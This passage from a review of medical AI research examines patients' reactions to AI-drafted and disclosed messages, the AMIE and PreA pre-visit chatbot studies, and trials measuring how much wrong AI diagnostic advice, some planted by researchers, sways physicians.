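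Few patients would read such a document, and many would struggle to understand it. But a patient group or a journalist could have read it for them. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) shows that the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. The governor then vetoed the amended bill.

### How patients react to AI-written messages

Some clinics may be reluctant to disclose that they use AI because they fear that patients will like their messages less. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues tested this with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025).

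Participants read fictional messages from patients, with replies written by either doctors or GPT-3.5. One patient wanted a refill, one asked about a side effect, and one had a scan that showed possible cancer. Each reply came with a statement that the doctor had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement. The researchers assigned these statements at random, so some were false. This let them separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the writing.

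Participants preferred the AI's replies to the doctors', rating them 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for on a five-point scale. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But participants were 0.13 points less satisfied with replies labeled as the AI's than with replies labeled as the doctor's, regardless of who wrote them. The share who were satisfied was 78% when replies were labeled as the AI's, 82% when they were labeled as the doctor's, and 81% when they had no label.

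The label therefore mattered less than the writing. If the two effects add up, and the study found no evidence against this, an AI reply labelled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply labelled as the doctor's. Patients might therefore be more satisfied after a clinic switched to AI drafts, even if it disclosed them.

Participants were about as satisfied with unlabeled messages as with messages labeled as written by a doctor. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask participants what they had assumed. If so, a clinic that doesn't disclose that AI wrote its messages leaves many patients believing a human did.

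The effect of the label did not clearly depend on how serious the topic was, which is surprising because the clinicians in Atlanta were much warier of AI with sicker patients. But participants were reading about someone else's scan, and might have cared more about who wrote the reply if the scan had been their own. They were also older and better educated than the committee as a whole, and took part in late 2023, when few people had received a message from an AI. Newer models probably write better replies than GPT-3.5, and patients may be more used to AI now, so the label could have a smaller effect today.

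The experiment can't show that patients are free of automation bias, although Cavalier and colleagues also take their results as a sign that they are. Doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so there were no wrong answers for an over-trusting patient to accept. A patient could also be slightly less satisfied with a message because AI wrote it and still follow all of its advice.

### Satisfaction and the chance to be wary

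Cavalier and colleagues conclude that clinics should disclose their use of AI even if patient satisfaction drops slightly. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them. They acknowledge an objection from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them.

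Disclosure can also help patients protect themselves. A patient who knows that AI drafted a message might check it against what they know, such as which drugs they take, and call the clinic if something looks wrong. A lower satisfaction score may be a good sign if it means that patients are reading more carefully, but it may also mean that disclosure makes them trust a good message less. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations. A better test would put a known error in some of the messages and count how many patients query the incorrect and correct messages, with and without disclosure.

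How a clinic words the notice also matters. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five versions. The version most often ranked first, by 33% of participants, said the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". The researchers say their health system is adopting it. It is short and reassuring, but "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker, and it says the doctor wrote the message even if AI wrote nearly all of it. Participants may have liked this version partly because it gives them little reason for concern.

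It would probably not satisfy AB 3030 either, because that law requires a notice that generative AI produced the message. But if the doctor had reviewed the message, a California clinic could use this wording or say nothing.

Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to be told when AI is used, which they think is ethically reasonable but hard to implement. The clinic would still have to tell all patients that it sometimes uses AI, because otherwise they wouldn't know they had a choice.

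## Chatbots that interview patients before a visit

In most experiments on patients' trust, people judge invented visits or messages. In two studies published in 2026, patients instead discussed their own complaint with a chatbot shortly before seeing a doctor. One was a small, closely supervised study in Boston with no comparison group. The other was a randomised trial with more than 2,000 participants at two hospitals in western China.

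### How the Boston clinic used AMIE

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. It had previously interviewed actors playing patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried it with real patients at a primary care practice between April and November 2025. The patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single problem, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. Each patient went through four steps:

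1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient answered AMIE's questions on a computer. AMIE chose its questions according to the diagnoses it was considering and the facts it still lacked. It then summarised what it had understood, invited corrections, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician.
2. A physician watched the whole chat through screen sharing. This supervisor had to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, if the AI distressed the patient, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.
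3. Research staff emailed the transcript and an automatic summary to the clinician who would see the patient.
4. The patient saw that clinician, who was never the supervisor, in person or remotely.

Asking patients to correct the summary is a sensible safeguard, because patients can check their own history much better than they can check a diagnosis.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. Google has since released newer models.

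### Safety and diagnosis

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with comments three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed version in October, which Google announced in Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. A summary of that version, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats and noted one made-up statement.

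A hundred chats are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of chats warranted a stop, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two of the three comments concerned emergencies, which ChatGPT Health also handled unreliably in the Mount Sinai test. Someone using AMIE alone would not have had that help.

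Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions established a final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and at the top in 55 (56%). AMIE's confidence rose during its chats whether or not its list was right, so it would not have helped anyone spot the ten cases it missed.

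The 90% may be slightly too high. In 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the clinician may have read AMIE's list first. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, though somewhat lower than in the others.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without being told which were which. They rated the overall quality as similar, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians had examined the patient and read the medical record. Many had also read AMIE's transcript, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done without it.

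### What patients and clinicians thought of AMIE

Patients completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before the chat, after the chat and after the visit. Their attitudes improved after the chat (*p* < 0.001) and stayed about the same after the visit. They saw AI as more useful and had fewer concerns about it.

Brodeur and colleagues describe this as a rise in trust, but the questionnaire measures attitudes to AI in general. When patients rated AMIE itself, fewer than half felt it seemed honest and trustworthy, and fewer than half believed it would keep their information confidential. Many gave neutral answers to these questions, and few gave unfavourable ones. Most would still be happy to use AMIE again, much as people in surveys use health chatbots despite low trust.

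Twenty patients also gave interviews. They often began sceptical but warmed to AMIE during the chat, describing it as empathetic and easy to understand. They still worried about privacy and about complex or high-risk problems, and thought AMIE suitable for primary care questions but not for emergencies. This limit was reasonable, since the study had not tested AMIE on patients who needed emergency care.

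We cannot tell from the change in attitudes whether the patients' trust was warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because everyone used much the same system and a less accurate AMIE might have impressed them just as much. Patients also completed the second questionnaire before seeing the clinician, when they had little to judge AMIE by except how the conversation felt. The visit let them compare AMIE's suggestions with a clinician's opinion, but average attitudes hardly changed. The average would not show whether some patients became more trusting and others less.

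Clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output. For the other 44 visits, they gave these answers:

| Clinician's opinion | Share of 44 visits |
|---|---|
| AMIE was helpful in preparing for the visit | 75% |
| They trusted the information from the chat | 64% |
| AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did | 57% |
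| AMIE was somewhat harmful | 2% (one visit) |

The third answer shows that many clinicians thought they had used AMIE's information, but it doesn't show whether the information improved their decisions. In interviews, clinicians said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it verifying them. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. That comparison implies a healthy amount of checking, because doctors don't normally act on a student's notes without confirming them. The supervisors were more worried, and warned that clinicians might rely on AMIE too much or fixate on the first diagnosis it suggested.

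### The PreA trial

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with people waiting to see a specialist. It ran on a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini. Many patients in China go to a hospital without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with almost no information about them.

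The researchers randomly assigned participants to use PreA alone (691 people), use it with help from a staff member (689), or not use it (689). About a fifth were caregivers rather than patients. The trial ran from February to April 2025 and involved 111 specialists in 24 fields.

The chat took about three and a half minutes. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, suggested tests, and one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. The specialist spent about 15 seconds reading it on the patient's phone just before the consultation. For patients who had not used PreA, the specialist received a report with only their age and sex.

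The table compares people who used PreA alone with those who did not use it. All ratings are on a five-point scale.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of how far the report helped care | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patient's rating of the physician's attentiveness | 3.87 | 3.36 |
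| Patient's satisfaction | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Patient's rating of future acceptability | 3.79 | 2.81 |

Consultations were about 76 seconds (29%) shorter, although specialists spent 11 seconds longer reading the report. People who had help from staff got much the same results as those who used PreA alone.

Patients who used PreA felt their specialist paid them more attention in less time. This is plausible, because a specialist who already knows why a patient has come can start with a relevant question. But patients knew whether they had used PreA, and those who had may have expected a better visit.

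The specialists' ratings are less impressive, because almost any account of a patient's symptoms would have been more helpful than a report of their age and sex. The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the time saved was due to AI, since a paper questionnaire or a nurse's note might have saved some of it too.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues also tested a version of PreA further trained on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. Experts rated its diagnoses of simulated patients at 2.47 out of five, compared with 4.67 for the version without that training. It reproduced the local doctors' habits, including skipped questions and an unfriendly tone. The Jordanian clinicians who wanted proof from their own hospitals had good reason to ask for local testing, but training a chatbot on local practice can make it worse.

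### Whether the specialists copied PreA

If specialists had adopted PreA's conclusions without thinking, their notes might have differed noticeably from those of specialists who had never seen a PreA report. Tao and colleagues looked for such a difference in 876 notes, 576 from visits with PreA and 300 from visits without it. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on two-thirds of the notes and then used it to predict which of the remaining notes came from visits with PreA.

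They scored the classifier with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really came from PreA visits, and recall is the share of all PreA notes that the classifier found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.57, which was not significantly better than chance (*P* = 0.81). Since 66% of the notes came from PreA visits, tossing a coin would give a precision of about 66% and a recall of 50%, for the same F1 of 0.57.

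Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt what PreA wrote. It is decent evidence that specialists did not copy its text on a large scale. But the researchers put the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, so the result may not apply to a clinic that puts the report in the medical record, where a doctor could paste it into a note.

The test is much less informative about over-reliance. A specialist who accepted a wrong diagnosis from PreA and wrote it up in their own words would have produced an ordinary-looking note. If this happened in a few visits out of a hundred, the classifier would probably have missed it. Tao and colleagues also compared diagnoses, tests and treatments separately and found no significant differences, but they compared only how many of each the specialists recorded, and replacing a correct diagnosis with a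 wrong one leaves that number unchanged.

Specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's report in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the remaining cases, the notes contained no diagnosis to compare. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's report more than nine times out of ten. They may have agreed because PreA was right or because they followed its report. The trial did not record what they would have concluded without the report, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from its data.

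Experts rated PreA's diagnoses 4.49 out of five and those in the specialists' notes 2.49. This does not settle the matter either, because the experts scored only cases in which PreA and the specialist agreed or the specialist's note was blank. They did not score the cases where the two disagreed, which would have been the most useful for finding PreA's mistakes.

The specialists thought PreA had some influence. Of the 111, 72 found it useful for making decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. This influence could be good, for example if PreA reminded a specialist of an overlooked diagnosis. If the classifier's result meant PreA had no effect on specialists' decisions, it would also mean PreA had not improved them.

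A better test would have patients in the comparison group use PreA too, but hide the report from their specialists. If specialists agreed with PreA much more often when they could see its report, they would probably be relying on it. Experts could then check whether that led to more correct diagnoses. Trials with deliberately wrong advice measure over-reliance more directly, but it would be unethical to run them with patients whose care depended on the advice.

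### Other reasons for favourable ratings

The Boston patients were unusually willing to try AI. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and only 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, had English as their main language, and were paid $25, later raised to $50. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* has a similar problem. It describes its participants, who were mostly older and highly educated, as early adopters.

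Selection is less of a problem in the PreA trial. The researchers assessed 2,332 people in hospital waiting rooms, and only 194 opted out or were excluded before random assignment. Participants in both groups had to be willing to use a chatbot, so willingness cannot explain the difference between the groups. However, the results may not apply to people who would refuse to use one.

The Boston patients' goodwill may partly reflect trust in the supervising physician. They knew that the physician was watching, and they talked to that physician before completing the second questionnaire. Similarly, people in Bracic and colleagues' experiment preferred an AI visit with a clinician present. The PreA results suggest that people can rate a visit highly without anyone helping them use the chatbot, but those patients were also about to see a specialist.

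People who use a chatbot at home often have no such backup. TechTarget reports that in a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, 42% of adults who had used AI chatbots to learn about their physical health did not follow up with a provider. It would be riskier for these people to trust a chatbot as much as patients come to trust a supervised one.

Novelty could also have raised the ratings. Some of the interviewed Boston patients joined to explore a new technology, and each patient in the study had only one chat. After ten chats, patients might find AMIE tedious, or trust it so much that they stop reading its summaries carefully. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients may also give more favorable answers when they know researchers are observing them.

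Even so, the Boston study adds to the surveys because Brodeur and colleagues questioned the same people before and after, so the improvement can't simply mean that trusting people are more likely to try AI. Something about taking part changed their attitudes. Without a comparison group, we can't say whether it was AMIE, the supervisor or the attention they received, and the study is weak support for the claim in Google's headline that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians.

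The favourable ratings are also consistent with surveys in which most Americans say they are uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment. This is because AMIE and PreA asked questions and offered suggestions, while a doctor made the decisions.

### Patients who feel less judged by a chatbot

Some patients may prefer to tell a chatbot about a problem because they expect a person to judge them. *How Are Patients Using Healthcare Chatbots?* (Hastings, 2025) interviews Matthew DeCamp, a physician who studied users of Livi, a chatbot in a Colorado health system's patient portal. Some users found Livi more private and less judgmental than a human, and wanted to ask it about sensitive matters such as mental health or trouble paying a bill. Brodeur and colleagues cite a related interview study in which not feeling judged increased some patients' trust, particularly in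 groups that have historically distrusted the health system.

These patients' distrust of people may be well founded. DeCamp acknowledges that clinicians still have biases, which affect where patients want to go first with sensitive topics. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study that designed a chatbot with people from ethnic minorities, argues that good experiences with a chatbot could build trust among people who fear discrimination and encourage them to seek care. It would take a trial to find out whether good experiences have these effects.

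TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes research in which users felt judged by chatbots meant to support them. A chatbot that never seems judgmental may still be biased. Users of the chatbot Livi did not want it to diagnose them, though DeCamp's team studied them before many of the recent advances in chatbots.

Patients may also misunderstand who will see what they write. Only one in three people in the Livi study knew the chatbot was fully automated, and some were unsure where their answers went. CU Anschutz's *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings* (2024) reports that perceptions differed by education, race and ethnicity, which could add to mistrust in groups whose trust is already fragile.

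This matters more for a chatbot that interviews patients before a visit. Livi did not put conversations in the patient's health record at the time of the study, but AMIE and PreA passed information from their conversations to the doctor. If a patient tells a chatbot about heavy drinking instead of telling a doctor, to avoid the doctor's disapproval, the doctor may still read about it a few minutes later. The information could improve the patient's care, but a patient who had not expected the doctor to see it might trust both the chatbot and the doctor less.

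## Physicians given wrong advice: trials in Pakistan and Spain

Two studies used fictional patients to measure how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. A team in Pakistan planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations and measured how much worse doctors did when they could read the flawed advice. A team in Spain left the AI's own mistakes in place and compared doctors who saw its suggestions with doctors who didn't.

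### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, later published in *NEJM AI*) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and GPT-4o's recommendations. A randomly chosen half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers meant the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and expected trained doctors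 to be able to identify them.

Three reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Physicians exposed to the errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The exposed physicians also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

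The average gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because half the cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap may have been larger among those who read the wrong advice.

However, the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If a flawed recommendation lowers a score by 28 points and appears in one case in 20, the average score falls by only 1.4 points. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would therefore do less damage overall, but it would not help a patient whose doctor follows one of the remaining mistakes. Doctors who rarely see errors may also get worse at catching them.

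The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14 points hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor would score 85% on a case with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice, a gap of 28 points. If the doctor would also score 57% alone, the wrong advice has not lowered their score, and the gap only reflects the benefit of correct advice. If the doctor would score 85% alone, the gap means that the wrong advice led them to abandon a good answer. Qazi and colleagues did not record the physicians' first answers, so nobody can calculate RSR, the share of correct first answers that physicians keep after wrong advice.

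Another trial by the same team suggests that the lack of correct advice could explain much of the gap. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with AI training averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. The two trials' scores are not directly comparable, but the doctors who received three wrong recommendations may still have done better than they would have without AI.

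### Wrong advice from a machine or a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection in their reply to the trial. Wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and a textbook with the same errors might have done as much harm. A drop in scores after wrong AI advice therefore does not by itself show automation bias. To isolate that bias, the trial would have needed a group that read the same wrong recommendations but believed a colleague had written them.

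An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues used nearly this design. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label, which supports the objection. Some clinicians even seem to defer more to people. In two of the studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when told it came from a human.

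The objection makes little difference to a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis, but it affects how to prevent such errors. If doctors defer to machines in particular, teaching doctors how LLMs fail might help. If any plausible wrong answer sways them, they need a way to check answers from any source. AI could still be the bigger problem, because one model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors.

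### Matching scrutiny to relative performance

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose that doctors match their scrutiny to how well the AI performs compared with them. Suppose that on one kind of case a doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 such cases, the AI will be right and the doctor wrong in 27, and the reverse will be true in seven. A doctor who always keeps their own answer will get those seven right but miss the 27. On a kind of case where the doctor is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, the numbers are reversed, and the doctor should be much harder to persuade.

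This rule is better than telling doctors to be sceptical of everything, and it fits the definition of calibration. But a doctor might reasonably check for a blood clot in the lung even where the AI is usually better, because missing one can kill the patient. The rule also requires a doctor to know two error rates that few hospitals measure, and even accurate rates would not identify the seven cases in which the doctor was right.

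The physicians in Pakistan could not have applied the rule well. GPT-4o's past performance would have encouraged them to trust it, but the researchers had made half of its recommendations wrong. The physicians needed a signal in each case of whether to trust the recommendation.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this follow-up trial, they gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average of ratings by three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

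This is promising, since the improvement is about half the size of the gap in the first trial. But the two cues were given together, so the benefit could be due to either. The test may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it is, because other LLMs can probably spot an error inserted into a sound answer more easily than an error that several models share. If all of them misdiagnosed a rare disease in the same way, the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis.

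### An assistant that listened in Spain

In the Spanish study, the AI generated the wrong suggestions itself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family physicians in Madrid each hold 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients in spring 2025, for a total of 260. GPT-4o played the patients, using 40 cases chosen to be difficult.

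Physicians had an assistant made by Medsys AI in 140 randomly chosen consultations and no assistant in the other 120. The assistant transcribed the conversation, looked up clinical guidelines, and displayed possible diagnoses with short reasons. It also suggested questions and examinations while the physician was still talking to the patient. It ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models now outperform. Physicians could not look anything up themselves in either condition.

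At the end of each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the list included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took about 35 seconds (11%) longer with the assistant.

Counting three diagnoses makes sense at this stage, because doctors use the list to decide which tests to order. It also favours the assistant, because a physician can add the AI's suggestion in third place without giving up their own. When only the first diagnosis counted, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (*P* = 0.08).

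The assistant also ran in the background when physicians could not see it, which let Cusacovich and colleagues make the comparison missing from the PreA trial of a pre-visit chatbot in China. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden.

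The 55.8% rate overstates over-reliance, because physicians made the same mistake as the AI in 38.8% of cases when its suggestion was hidden, perhaps because the symptoms pointed to a more common disease. Only the extra 17 points, or about nine of the 51 consultations in which a wrong suggestion was on screen, can be an effect of seeing the suggestion.

Even those nine are uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +36.8 points (*P* = 0.09). The result is consistent with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

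The hidden baseline is just as useful for correct suggestions. The table uses the study's unadjusted counts and assumes the main suggestion was right in every consultation where it wasn't classed as wrong.

| AI's main suggestion | Physician agreed when it was hidden | Physician agreed when it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

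Agreement rose by similar amounts in both rows, but it had less room to rise in the first. Of the physicians who would otherwise have disagreed, about half seem to have switched when the suggestion was right and a little over a quarter when it was wrong. They could apparently tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but far from reliably.

Some physicians who followed a wrong suggestion would apparently have given the correct diagnosis without it. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 61 consultations without the assistant and 79 with it. Subtracting the cases in which they agreed with a correct suggestion leaves 14 correct diagnoses in the 47 consultations where a wrong suggestion was hidden, and six in the 51 where it was shown. These numbers are small, and the physicians and cases in the two groups were not identical. Still, the difference may help explain why the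 assistant improved the first diagnosis less than the list of three, since it supplied some correct answers but displaced others.

The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. Accuracy with the assistant was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest. Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They counted a case as difficult if physicians without the assistant got it wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. A case that three physicians happened to miss would count as hard, and the next group would probably do better on it with or without AI. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the result as a hypothesis.

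The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, whose product they were testing and which supplied the licence. There was less scope for favouritism because the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used the assistant, and the researchers published their data and code. But the design favoured the product, because the comparison group could not consult guidelines or a colleague, as doctors can at work.

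### Doctors who scored lower than the AI alone

Evidence suggests that doctors don't gain everything they could from right advice, which makes wrong advice more of a concern. In the best-known study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and their median score was 76%. The other half scored 74% without GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

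One explanation is that physicians under-relied on GPT-4 and did not take good answers that it offered. But Goh and colleagues did not record what physicians thought before consulting GPT-4, so we cannot tell from the trial how often this happened. Physicians may also have asked poor questions. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while physicians wrote their own. Of the 50 physicians, 14 had used the chatbot no more than once.

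The 92% was also a score rather than a rate of correct diagnoses. It included points for listing the findings for and against each possibility and for proposing next steps, which an LLM does in full and a busy doctor may cut short. The figure came from three runs on the six cases, and the model's lead over physicians working without it had a 95% interval of 2 to 30 percentage points.

In later trials, physicians did better with AI than without it, but the trials have not shown that physicians with AI outperform AI alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about testing and treatment in five cases, and those with GPT-4 did better than those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that the physicians with GPT-4 took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues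 in which physicians improved with the AI's opinion, whether it served as a first or a second opinion, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. The Spanish study also found no significant difference between physicians with the assistant and the assistant alone.

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in a *JAMA* essay that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct its work is likely to make care worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, in which adding AI improved people's results when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened the AI's results when the AI was better.

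You would expect that pattern from people who cannot tell when the AI is wrong, because a more accurate AI gives them more right answers to overrule by mistake. Emanuel and colleagues also blame a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate.

Their case has weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and some studies still find that doctors match or beat AI. An average score could also hide the value of a doctor who misses some ordinary diagnoses but prevents a few disasters. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

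Physicians in the trial by Goh's team would probably have scored higher if they had trusted GPT-4 more, but more trust in the AI would have led physicians in the trial by Qazi's team to follow more of the planted errors. To avoid both problems, doctors have to choose better when to follow the AI.

### Judging one recommendation at a time

Jackson and colleagues' review gives the broadest evidence on whether clinicians can make that choice. It covers 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Incorrect advice lowered performance in nine of the ten studies that tested this. In some studies, though, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and felt less confident after wrong advice.

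Agreeing with wrong advice less often than with right advice is only limited evidence that physicians judged the advice well. In the Spanish trial, the answers physicians gave without seeing any suggestions matched 64% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, because physicians often knew the right answer already.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians' trust in AI may be roughly appropriate when groups of clinicians are compared, but not for individual recommendations. More experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less, which is reasonable because they have less to gain from it. In two studies, they were also less likely than junior colleagues to follow wrong advice. But clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations were right.

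Experience gave radiologists only partial protection against wrong advice in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

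Other results are more reassuring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which fluent explanations of wrong AI advice reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first judged whether a sample had more than 25% tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments.

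In 29 of those 67 changes, the expert corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, the expert abandoned a correct judgement. The paper puts automation bias at about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. In many of those assessments, the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so there was no wrong advice to resist. The rate must be higher among assessments in which the AI gave wrong advice that contradicted the expert.

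The radiologists may have differed from the other experts because their task was harder to check. A physician who knows a disease well can compare an explanation with that knowledge, but a radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has little to go on except the same image the AI has supposedly analyzed. The trust built by ten correct answers may also have mattered, which is worrying because a good product will build trust in the same way.

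Most of this evidence predates conversational assistants. Only three of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies used LLMs, and 29 involved images or video. An LLM can give reasons and answer questions, which should make its mistakes easier to find but can also make them more convincing. Citing sources is not a simple safeguard, because Chanda and colleagues found that citations made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice.

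### The limits of AI training

The 20-hour course was not enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors, even though it covered critical evaluation. It may still have helped, but all 44 physicians had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

In the few studies of AI knowledge that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and greater knowledge or experience of AI either had no effect on their performance or made it worse. Familiarity might lead people to rely on a tool more without making them better at judging it.

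Training might do more to help doctors benefit from good advice. The trained physicians in the Lahore team's other trial gained 28 points from GPT-4o, while Goh's physicians, who had no such course, gained almost nothing from GPT-4. But the trials took place in different countries with different models, and the Pakistani physicians started from a much lower score, so only a trial that randomly assigned the training could show whether it made the difference.

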